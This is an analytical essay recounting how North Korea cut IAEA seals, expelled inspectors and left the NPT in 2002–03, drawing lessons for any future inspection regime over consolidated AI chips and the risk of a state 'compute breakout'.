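# North Korea's Seizure of Safeguarded Plutonium and What It Implies for Monitored AI Chips

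## Background: nuclear safeguards, AI chips and the meaning of breakout

In December 2002 North Korea expelled the international inspectors monitoring its stored reactor fuel, and it later made nuclear weapons from the plutonium in that fuel. Several recent proposals for limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would put the specialised chips that AI runs on under similar monitoring. The chips would be kept in declared facilities open to inspectors, and most of those facilities would be on the territory of the states under inspection. A government could therefore, in principle, expel the inspectors and keep the chips. How much that would matter depends on how fast the state could put the chips to a forbidden use, compared with how fast anyone else could react.

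### The non-proliferation bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and rests on an exchange (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass weapons on or help others build them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are the inspections, accounting and equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. In return, these members keep the right to civil nuclear energy and a claim on other members' help with it. Baker (2023),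 in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted only ten states that have not given up nuclear weapons by treaty, made up of the original five and five more that belong to no such agreement.

Under the exchange, a state keeps the nuclear material it has promised not to misuse. The treaty does not forbid members to own reactors, or plants that extract plutonium from reactor fuel, as long as inspectors can check them.

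Article X also lets a member withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. Inspections also depend on membership. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation), the comprehensive safeguards agreements that NPT members sign stay in force only while the state remains in the NPT.

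### How inspectors keep track of material

The IAEA runs a large safeguards system. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA says its inspections covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024.

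Nuclear safeguards start with accounting. At a storage pond for used fuel rods, for example, the operator keeps a ledger of the rods, the state reports the totals to the IAEA, and inspectors visit to compare the ledger with what is in the water. Because a state that wanted to remove rods secretly might leave dummies in their place, inspectors count the rods and also test that they are genuine, for instance with a viewing device that picks up the glow radioactive fuel gives off under water.

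Between visits, the IAEA monitors sites with seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened whatever it closes. In the simplest kind, a loop of metal wire or optical fibre runs through the lid of a container, and both ends meet in a small body with its own number and markings. The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary also describes a battery-powered kind that monitors the loop continuously and logs each opening and closing. For one fibre seal, called COBRA, inspectors photograph the seal's unique signature when they fit it and compare a new picture at every later visit, as the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* explains. The IAEA houses its current camera model in a container that reveals tampering, gives it batteries that last through long power cuts, and encrypts the images. Some cameras send their data to the agency live, where the state has agreed to that. Inspectors review data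 from the others on site.

If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing odd, inspectors can rely on their last count instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge." A broken seal does not prove theft, since people also break seals by accident and in emergencies. To find out whether any material is missing, inspectors have to measure it again, which requires the state to let them in.

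All of this equipment detects and reports but does not hold the material in place. A seal only prevents someone from getting into a container without leaving a trace. Anyone with wire cutters who doesn't mind being detected can get inside in a minute. The glossary's definition can mislead on this point, because it describes a seal as preventing access to a container unless someone opens the seal or breaks the container.

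The IAEA does not post guards. If a state turns inspectors away or removes seals, the agency can only report these acts, which the 2001 edition of its glossary classes as possible anomalies. Its 35-member Board of Governors can then find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the Security Council. Any pressure or force after that has to come from governments. Safeguards are also meant to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, which presumably works best on governments that fear discovery. The 2022 edition of the glossary acknowledges that nobody can really quantify this deterrent effect.

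### From reactor fuel to a weapon

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state that wants a useful amount has to make it, starting in a reactor. Atoms of uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, capture neutrons there and turn in stages into plutonium-239 (Carnegie Endowment, *A Plutonium Primer*, 2004).

The second stage is spent fuel, the used rods that operators have taken out of a reactor. They contain the new plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and highly radioactive waste. Nobody can build a bomb from the rods in this form, and the radiation makes them dangerous to handle.

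In the third step, reprocessing, plant operators dissolve the spent fuel rods in nitric acid and chemically separate the plutonium from the solution. The United States developed the method in its wartime weapons programme and used some of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) recounts. The chemistry is well established. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* compares reprocessing with uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, which is harder because it has to separate atoms of the same element by weight. The main obstacle in reprocessing is radiation, which forces operators to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

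The last step is to build the weapon. Engineers turn the separated plutonium into metal, shape it into components and assemble these with the explosives and other non-nuclear parts.

The IAEA plans its inspections around two estimates. One is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for losses during processing and so is more than the minimum needed for an explosion. A skilled designer might need less.

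The other estimate is the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal components. The IAEA puts it at one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. The estimate is this short because it assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. It also leaves out the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the weapon. A state that still had to repair its reprocessing plant would take longer.

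The IAEA derives its timeliness goals from conversion times. Each goal is the longest time the agency aims to let pass between a diversion and its detection. The table lists the conversion times alongside the goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary. Highly enriched uranium, the other main bomb material, has the same conversion times and goals as plutonium.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting diversion |
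|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspection intervals are tied to conversion times because a state could otherwise finish converting the material long before inspectors returned. If they checked a pond of spent fuel once a year, a state could take the rods the day after a visit and have metal components in three months, some nine months before the next check. Checking every three months closes most of that gap, but three months is the slow end of the estimate, so a state that needed only one month could finish two months before the next check. The match is looser still for plutonium that is already metal, which takes days to convert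 but is checked monthly. Under the 2001 glossary, detection and conversion times need only correspond approximately, and intervals can be longer in states where the agency is satisfied that no secret nuclear activity exists.

The agency still works to such goals. In July 2025 it reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that a check was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It could only remind Iran because it could not verify the uranium without Iran's consent to a visit.

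### AI chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. In training, an automated procedure runs data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Many chips can do both, so an inspector who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are being used for.

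The size of a training run can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations that chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts two openly available models of that year, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

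Total FLOP is the number of chips times their speed times how long they run. An H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run job might get 40% of that in practice. On those assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while ten thousand would need about three days, so a small cluster is a poor tool for a large training run. Real projects would take longer because they also spend time on preparation and failed runs.

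This is largely why some people propose chip consolidation, which means gathering AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities open to inspection. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, fear that developers will build AI far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control it, and that human extinction could follow. Others worry more about misuse or about military instability between rival powers. Advanced chips are more promising to monitor than methods and software, which are easy to copy and hard to count. The chips are expensive and specialised, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are needed by the thousand for the most advanced models. Baker examined the nuclear precedent for this kind of monitoring and was cautiously optimistic, concluding that with substantial preparation the foreseeable verification problems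 would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

### Breakout and secret cheating

Baker's optimism concerns verification, which is mainly a defence against secret cheating, where a state stays in the agreement and hopes that nobody notices its violations. The state may falsify records, interfere with cameras, borrow material from another site during an inspection, or build an undeclared plant. Safeguards have a mixed record against such cheating. Baker found that early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme behind those sites became known or ended before it produced a bomb. The stronger system that followed had no known major failure.

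Breakout is an open or detected rush to acquire a forbidden capability before others can stop it. It depends on speed rather than secrecy. In 1992, the IAEA's analyses pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, which looked like secret cheating. Ten years later, the country turned to breakout and cut the seals in full view of the agency. Better seals and cameras would have added little the second time, because the existing ones had already alerted the agency.

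The response window matters most in a breakout. It is the time between the breakout's discovery and the point at which a response would come too late. The NPT's three-month notice period for withdrawal does not guarantee a long window, because converting plutonium in spent fuel into metal components takes up to three months. A fully prepared state that gave notice and started work the same day could therefore have the components by the time it was legally free to make them.

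The two methods can also combine. The IAEA's conversion times apply to a state that has already made all its other preparations, perhaps in secret, and needs only the material. In a compute breakout, a state takes AI chips that were under monitoring and uses them for AI development that an agreement forbids. The state could likewise assemble the data, software and staff while inspectors were still on site, and seize the chips last.

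## 1985 to 2002: how North Korea's plutonium came to be stored under seal

North Korea made its plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of the capital, Pyongyang. The reactor started up in 1986 and is based on a 1950s British design. Graphite slows the neutrons, carbon dioxide gas carries off the heat, and the fuel is natural uranium metal, which needs no enrichment. Most of the design was public, and North Korea had its own uranium and graphite, so it could build the reactor with little foreign help. This type of reactor also suits weapons work, and Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, estimated that the one at Yongbyon could produce about one bomb's worth of weapons-grade plutonium a year.

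North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, shortly before the reactor started. The Soviet Union had reportedly made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. NPT members have eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea did so in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). In the meantime, the reactor ran without inspectors, and North Korea built a reprocessing plant nearby, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. When inspectors arrived, they had to work out what had happened over the previous six years as well as count what was there.

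### The samples of 1992

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated just under 100 grams of plutonium, about 1% of a significant quantity. It said all of this plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods, which it had reprocessed in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium, to pick up traces too small to see. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and the United States then analysed the samples.

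One test dated the plutonium by its americium content. Reactor plutonium includes plutonium-241, a form of the element that decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Reprocessing removes nearly all the americium, so the amount in a trace shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The glove-box traces pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only one.

Another test compared the mix of isotopes in the plutonium with that in the waste. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so the proportions show how long the fuel was there. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of rods should match, but these did not. The proportions also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor than North Korea claimed, and so had contained more plutonium.

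North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might account for some of the discrepancies, but not for the glove-box traces. North Korea had agreed to the wipe samples voluntarily. Former IAEA staff interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, published by the American government laboratory PNNL, recall that the North Koreans had no idea how much the new technique could reveal.

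The samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, but not whether the excess was grams or kilograms. It was a few tens of grams at most if it came from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, but could be enough for a bomb if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. The Yongbyon reactor was idle for about 70 days in 1989. Albright calculated that this was long enough to unload between half and all of its fuel, containing 7 to 14 kg of plutonium. Nobody has confirmed that North Korea unloaded fuel then, but the CIA relied on that possibility when it judged that the country had produced enough plutonium for one or possibly two weapons.

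More waste samples could have narrowed the range. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared. It had covered one with earth and landscaped it. The other was a two-storey building that looked like it had only one storey because earth was banked around the lower floor. Inspectors had walked through that building in September 1992, before they had the photographs, and had seen no sign of a basement. When they asked to come back, North Korea refused, saying both places were military sites.

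### The withdrawal notice of 1993

On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's Board demanded a special inspection of the two sites, the first time the agency had used its power to examine undeclared places. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council, with China and Pakistan abstaining, invited North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

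The United States opened direct talks instead. On 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal. Article X of the treaty has no provision for suspending a notice, so it was unclear whether North Korea would have to wait another three months or only the remaining day if it revived the withdrawal.

The two sides also disagreed about what the suspension meant for inspections. The agency held that North Korea remained a treaty member and that its safeguards agreement applied in full (IAEA, 1994). North Korea let inspectors do little more than service cameras and seals. By December 1993, Blix was telling the Board that such limited checks gave no meaningful assurance that the declared plants were being used peacefully.

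### Unloading the reactor and planning a strike

In April 1994 North Korea shut down the reactor to change its fuel. The roughly 7,700 rods in the core were the best remaining evidence of the reactor's history. If they were the original rods from 1986, as North Korea maintained, it could not have reprocessed an earlier load. To test this, inspectors wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions. They needed the positions to interpret their measurements, because fuel at the centre of a core receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge.

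North Korea refused, and began unloading in May without the safeguards the agency had asked for. It had told the IAEA the job would take two months, but with a second unloading machine and crews working around the clock, it removed nearly all the fuel in less than one. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later in the storage pond, but by then nobody could have told where in the core each rod had been, and the agency declined. On 2 June Blix told the Security Council that the agency had lost the chance to select the rods.

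Inspectors saw the later part of the unloading, and North Korea let them keep watching the rods in the pond. So although the agency lost the evidence about plutonium from before 1992, it kept track of the much larger amount in the newly unloaded fuel.

The crisis then became military. The IAEA cut off technical aid, North Korea resigned from the agency, and on 16 June the United States proposed sanctions, which North Korea had said would mean war. That spring the Clinton administration had reportedly made detailed plans for an air attack on Yongbyon to destroy the reprocessing plant and entomb the plutonium in the reactor (Pollack 2003, *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*). Senior officials assumed that an attack would set off a full-scale war on the peninsula, and opinions still differ on whether they would have gone ahead. North Korea was also moving the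 plutonium out of the reactor, and by about 10 June nearly all of the fuel was in the pond.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in mid-June and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, who offered to freeze the nuclear programme in exchange for talks. Kim died three weeks later, but the talks resumed in August.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to stop operating the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant within a month, and to stop building two much larger reactors. It also agreed to remain in the NPT and let the IAEA monitor the freeze.

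In return, the United States would organise a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors are less suited to making weapons plutonium. The two would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea was to pay more than half. Until the first was ready, the United States would arrange for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy North Korea said it was giving up. Both governments would ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations, and the United States would give formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

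The order of these steps was the most important part of the text. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities until a significant part of the new reactors was complete, just before their key nuclear components arrived. It did not have to finish dismantling its old plants until the new reactors were complete. The spent fuel would stay in storage during construction, and the two governments would later find a way to dispose of it that did not involve reprocessing in North Korea.

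### What the IAEA watched at Yongbyon

The rods were in poor condition. Alvarez, an American official who led the first US delegation to the site in November 1994, found them in metal baskets in a murky pool about the size of a backyard swimming pool (Alvarez 2003). Another 700 or so damaged rods lay in a dry pit near the reactor. The magnesium alloy casing of this kind of fuel corrodes in water, and the uranium inside can catch fire once exposed to air. Operators elsewhere usually reprocess such fuel soon after removing it from the reactor. If the rods had kept corroding, North Korea would have had a safety argument for reprocessing them.

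American contractors and North Korean workers therefore packed the rods for longer storage, at a cost of about $20 million. They cleaned the rods under water and loaded them into some 400 stainless steel canisters, about 20 rods in each. Each canister had a lid with about 20 bolts and was filled with argon and a little oxygen to slow corrosion. According to Wolfsthal's *Getting Back to Go* (2003), the canisters then went into underwater racks, and the IAEA put its seals on the racks. The agency and the US Department of Energy recorded each canister's serial number and how many rods it held. Work began in April 1996 and was about 95% complete by January 1998.

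*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives the most detailed public account of the monitoring. The table draws on that report and on Wolfsthal's description of the fuel.

| Place | Condition under the freeze | Main checks | What inspectors could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel pond | About 8,000 rods, nearly all in canisters | Seals and surveillance | How much plutonium the rods contained |
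| Small reactor and fuel fabrication plant | Shut down | Seals, cameras and short-notice visits | What went on in some support buildings |
| Reprocessing plant | Idle, apart from brief monthly maintenance runs | Seals, cameras and short-notice visits | Whether anyone had altered the liquid waste, or run equipment for longer than allowed |
| Two larger reactors | Construction stopped | Visits a few times a year to compare photographs | Whether North Korea had made parts it did not show |

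Fifteen cameras ran day and night, according to the IAEA. Inspectors worked in pairs, typically on two-week missions. They usually announced their visits the evening before, but could also inspect with only 20 minutes to an hour's notice. The agency was confident that the plants were not operating and that construction had stopped.

The IAEA knew less about the fuel itself. North Korea let the teams weigh the rods and take a basic radiation reading, enough to show that each was uranium metal that had been in a reactor. It refused the detailed measurements that would have made each rod identifiable and shown how much plutonium it held. IAEA (1999) reported that North Korea was still refusing them. Every figure for the plutonium in the pond is therefore an estimate based on how the reactor probably ran. Albright estimated 25 kg, give or take 8 kg, which is about three significant quantities.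 Wolfsthal estimated 25 to 30 kg and thought it enough for five or six weapons.

North Korea also kept the reprocessing plant in working order. It told the inspectors that the plant's mixer-settlers, the machines that separate plutonium from uranium and waste, had to be run regularly so that they would work if the Agreed Framework collapsed. The IAEA allowed a short run each month while inspectors watched. IAEA (1998) reported that in May 1998 North Korea asked for some seals at the plant to be removed for further maintenance. The monthly runs helped to keep the plant close to the level of readiness on which the IAEA bases its conversion time for spent fuel.

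The practical disputes reflected a deeper disagreement about why the inspectors were there. The agency held that it was acting under the 1992 safeguards agreement, which bound North Korea as an NPT member. North Korea maintained that it accepted monitoring of the frozen plants solely because of its deal with the United States. On that view, the inspectors' right to stay would end if the deal did.

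### Why the rods and the plant stayed

The sealed fuel sat about 400 metres from the plant that could extract its plutonium. American negotiators accepted delay partly because North Korea would not compromise. US officials told GAO that North Korea had insisted on postponing the inspection of its past nuclear activities, and that it saw the delay as leverage to make Washington keep its promises. North Korea presumably held on to the fuel and the plant for the same reason. It faced a wait of nearly a decade for two reactors, so it had little reason to give up its main bargaining asset at the start.

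The officials also argued that the United States would lose little if North Korea backed out. North Korea would have gained some fuel oil, some help with storing its rods and, at worst, the "empty shells" of two reactors, while its programme would have been frozen until then. They pointed out that the freeze was stricter than the NPT because it banned reprocessing even under inspection. Critics replied that the deal rewarded a state for breaking its obligations and would encourage others to do the same. But Fischer judged that nobody had a credible alternative, and that without the deal North Korea would have gone on building reactors and separating plutonium.

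The officials' argument was sound when the alternative was no agreement. It was weaker as an account of what North Korea would have if it left, because the officials counted what the country would receive from others but not what it already held. North Korea would still have the 25 kg of plutonium, which would be easier to use in some ways because the canisters had slowed the fuel's corrosion and, as Alvarez noted, eight years of radioactive decay had made the rods less dangerous for workers to move.

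There was also no firm plan for taking the fuel away. In a 1997 report, GAO noted that disposing of it and dismantling the plants would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that no agreement obliged the United States, KEDO or North Korea to pay.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Albright's method makes a rough estimate possible. A reactor of this type produces about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium for each megawatt of heat it generates over a full day. Annual output in kilograms is therefore

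P × C × 365 × 0.0009

where P is the reactor's full heat output in megawatts and C is the share of full power it averages over the year. The small reactor had a P of about 25. At 60% of full power, the average for commercial reactors of its type, it would have made about 5 kg a year, or 40 kg over the eight years of the freeze. That is more than the pond already held.

The larger reactors could have added far more. In 1994 Albright projected that all three would produce about 600 kg between the end of that year and 2002, including 360 kg of lower-grade plutonium from the largest. His projection assumed the two unfinished reactors would start up in 1997 and 1998, which now looks too early. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, thought even the smaller of the two was then still a few years from completion.

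Pollack gives another common figure, 275 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year from the two large reactors. Albright estimated their size at 200 and about 700 megawatts of heat, and his formula gives 275 kg only if they averaged about 93% of full power. He assumed 60% in his own projection, and thought even the small reactor could probably sustain no more than 80%. The 40 kg estimate is firmer than the estimates of hundreds of kilograms, which depend on construction and operation going well. None of these estimates includes the 25 kg in the pond, because the freeze delayed the use of that plutonium but did not remove it.

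### What each side failed to deliver

The reactors ran far behind schedule. KEDO broke ground in August 1997 but did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, although the whole project was due to be finished in 2003. Oil deliveries also slipped, and Washington was slow to ease sanctions. Republican leaders, who took control of Congress just after the signing, wanted to kill the deal, Alvarez recalled, and they funded even the canning grudgingly. By spring 1998 North Korea had halted the American work on the fuel in protest and was threatening to reopen frozen plants, as Diamond (1998) reported in *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon*. North Korea later agreed to let the canning resume, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

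North Korea kept its central promise to leave the plants idle and the fuel alone, and senior American officials acknowledged as late as 2001 that it was meeting its obligations. But it never fully accounted for its earlier plutonium. It refused to let the IAEA monitor the waste tanks, and seventeen rounds of technical talks produced no progress on the key issues.

By 2002 KEDO planned to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005, and North Korea had to be in full compliance before then. The IAEA had estimated in 2000 that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years, so the checks needed to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002. North Korea would not discuss a programme for them. When a dispute over suspected secret uranium enrichment broke out in October 2002, the rods were still in their pond and the reprocessing plant was still standing.

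## December 2002 to January 2003: the seals, the expulsion and the withdrawal

The dispute that ended the freeze was about uranium rather than the plutonium under seal. In early October 2002 James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. American officials said afterwards that the North Koreans had admitted it. In November a North Korean state broadcast called the charge a fabrication, as Kerr reported in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. The broadcast said North Korea had told the visitors only that it was entitled to nuclear weapons if the United States broke their agreement.

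In early November, North Korean officials told two private American visitors that the country would neither confirm nor deny the programme. The visitors, former ambassador to South Korea Donald Gregg and the journalist Don Oberdorfer, spent more than nine hours in meetings in Pyongyang. Gregg thought some of the officials' remarks came very close to an admission. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002* collects both men's accounts.

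The American evidence seems to have come mostly from purchases. According to Sigal's notes of an official briefing, Washington had seen signs for about a year, and they became clearer that summer with large shipments of aluminium or special steel. Washington still lacked information about the plant and did not know how far the work had progressed. Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, said the programme was at an early stage and would take a long time to produce a few weapons. He also warned that if North Korea abandoned the Agreed Framework, it could make a significant number of plutonium weapons relatively quickly. Intelligence officials thought it could recover enough plutonium for about six weapons within six months.

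So the Bush administration had reason to think that the stored fuel was the more immediate danger, but it was unwilling to keep providing benefits to a government that it believed had cheated. Gregg and Oberdorfer brought back a letter in which Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son and successor, offered to resolve the nuclear issue if the United States recognised North Korea's sovereignty and promised not to attack. The White House told them that talks would reward bad behaviour. On 14 November KEDO announced that it would suspend fuel oil deliveries from December. North Korea had described the Agreed Framework in November as hanging by a thread, and the oil was the main benefit it still received. Nobody can know whether North Korea would have kept the freeze if the deliveries had continued.

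The IAEA had written to North Korea twice in October to ask whether the enrichment programme existed. NPT members may enrich uranium, but they must declare it and accept safeguards. On 29 November the agency's Board passed a resolution demanding an answer. North Korea rejected the resolution in a letter that reached the agency on 4 December and did not address the question.

### The request to remove the equipment

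On 12 December, Ri Je Son, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, wrote to Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, that North Korea was lifting the freeze so that it could generate electricity. Ri asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras from all the country's nuclear facilities, and said North Korea would act alone if the agency was slow. The main record of what followed is the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), which ElBaradei sent to the Board on 30 December.

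ElBaradei replied the same day. Restarting the plants under inspection would not have broken the NPT, but the agency would need to monitor them differently once they were operating. He asked North Korea to leave the equipment in place while experts from both sides worked out the new monitoring.

Ri answered on 14 December that the freeze came from the deal with the United States and so did not concern the agency. He invited the inspectors to watch the seals and cameras being removed and to collect them. ElBaradei wrote back that the agency needed time to decide which devices it could remove and which had to stay. A week later North Korea went ahead without waiting for that decision.

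### Ten days in late December

On 21 December North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the small reactor and disabled its surveillance equipment. They also removed the devices guarding some damaged fuel rods in dry storage there. Inspectors at the site reported this to ElBaradei that day, and the agency sent North Korea a list of the equipment it needed to keep.

North Korea ignored the list and, on 22 December, cut every seal and disabled every camera at the pond that held roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods. On 23 December it cut seals on equipment and on large quantities of scrap nuclear material at the fuel fabrication plant. On 23 and 24 December it also cut the seals at the reprocessing plant, which had covered a small amount of already separated plutonium.

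The North Koreans did all this openly. Yousry Abushady, who was responsible for the inspections and in contact with the team, recalled that they covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. Around a hundred officials and staff watched the removal of the monitoring equipment. They treated the inspectors with respect, and the inspectors never feared for their safety. According to the IAEA, the team brought home all the metal seals that the North Koreans had cut, along with the tapes and video cards from the cameras. The agency therefore kept its footage from before the shutdown but received none afterward.

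With the cameras off, the agency's only remaining on-site source of information was two inspectors. They could still report when North Korea moved fresh fuel, which it needed to restart the reactor. By 26 December it had moved about 1,000 rods, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). A day later, about 2,000 of the 8,000 rods the reactor needed were in a store near it. North Korea told the inspectors that it would restart the reactor within one to two months.

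On 27 December Ri wrote again, arguing that the inspectors' mission had "automatically" ended with the freeze and that ElBaradei should withdraw them. He added that North Korea would prepare to run the reprocessing plant, and said this was to safely store spent fuel that would come from power plants the country had not finished building.

The electricity argument was also weak. In PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Orders U.N. Nuclear Inspectors to Leave* (2002), Albright pointed out that the small reactor's turbine produced very little power, and that a country wanting only electricity had no reason to unseal a reprocessing plant.

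ElBaradei replied that the safeguards agreement required the inspectors to stay. On 28 December officials at Yongbyon told the two inspectors that there would be no answer to his letter and that they should leave immediately. They left on 31 December.

ElBaradei told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that North Korea was not diverting nuclear material. The agency would have to put the equipment back and measure the material again to restore continuity of knowledge. Even that would have left doubts about the spent fuel, because North Korea had never let the agency identify the individual rods.

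Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that critics who treat the North Korean case as a failure of the NPT overlook how well the system exposed violations. The December record supports this. The agency learned of the first broken seals within hours, and its inspectors were still reporting when North Korea moved the fresh fuel. But the agency could not stop any of this, as Peh and Park also accept.

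### How long it took

On 6 January 2003 the Board deplored North Korea's actions and called on it to restore the seals and cameras. North Korea announced on 10 January that it was leaving the NPT. The table counts the days from Ri's first letter, the earliest formal notice that the monitoring was in danger.

| Date | Event | Days since first letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze | 0 |
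| 21 December | It cuts the first seals, at the reactor | 9 |
| 22 December | It ends monitoring of the spent fuel pond | 10 |
| 24 December | It completes the removal of seals at the reprocessing plant | 12 |
| 27 December | It orders the inspectors out | 15 |
| 31 December | The last inspectors leave | 19 |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the NPT | 29 |
| 11 January | The withdrawal takes effect, by North Korea's count | 30 |
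| 10 April | The withdrawal takes effect, counting three months from the announcement | 119 |

Other governments had ten days between the letter and the loss of monitoring at the pond. A government that took the 14 November oil suspension as its warning had 38 days, but at that point it could only have guessed what North Korea would do.

North Korea ended the monitoring of the spent fuel 20 days before the date on which it claimed to be free of the treaty, and 109 days before the later date. The 109-day gap is longer than the upper end of the IAEA's range for the conversion time of spent fuel. The notice period is useful as a warning only if the state leaves the material alone until the period ends, which North Korea did not do.

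### North Korea's case

North Korea explained its reasons at length later in January through its state news agency. KCNA (2003) blamed the whole dispute on American hostility. It called President George W. Bush's speech of January 2002, which placed North Korea in an "axis of evil", little short of a declaration of war. It also claimed that the United States had marked the country for a pre-emptive nuclear attack.

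This had some basis. Kerr noted that a leaked American review of nuclear policy listed North Korea among the countries against which the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons, and that a separate strategy report in September 2002 stressed pre-emptive attacks and mentioned North Korea by name. But the leaked review did not mention pre-emptive nuclear strikes. Bush had said in Seoul that he had no intention of attacking North Korea, and American officials promised not to invade in a joint statement with Japan and South Korea on 7 January. North Korea wanted a treaty, however, and KCNA complained that the United States had never given the formal assurances promised in the Agreed Framework.

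KCNA also listed other unmet promises. It said the contract for the two light-water reactors was almost eight months late, and fuel oil came irregularly instead of in equal monthly instalments of about 40,000 tonnes. Washington had waited until September 1999 to announce a substantial easing of sanctions, it said, and had then done too little. KCNA argued that if the reactors had been on schedule, the main non-nuclear parts would have arrived around 2000 and North Korea would have accepted full inspections.

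The delays were real, but KCNA exaggerated how much electricity North Korea had lost through the freeze. It claimed that the country had given up graphite reactors with a capacity of more than two million kilowatts that could have produced electricity immediately. The IAEA described the two larger reactors as partly built, with planned outputs of 50,000 and 200,000 kilowatts.

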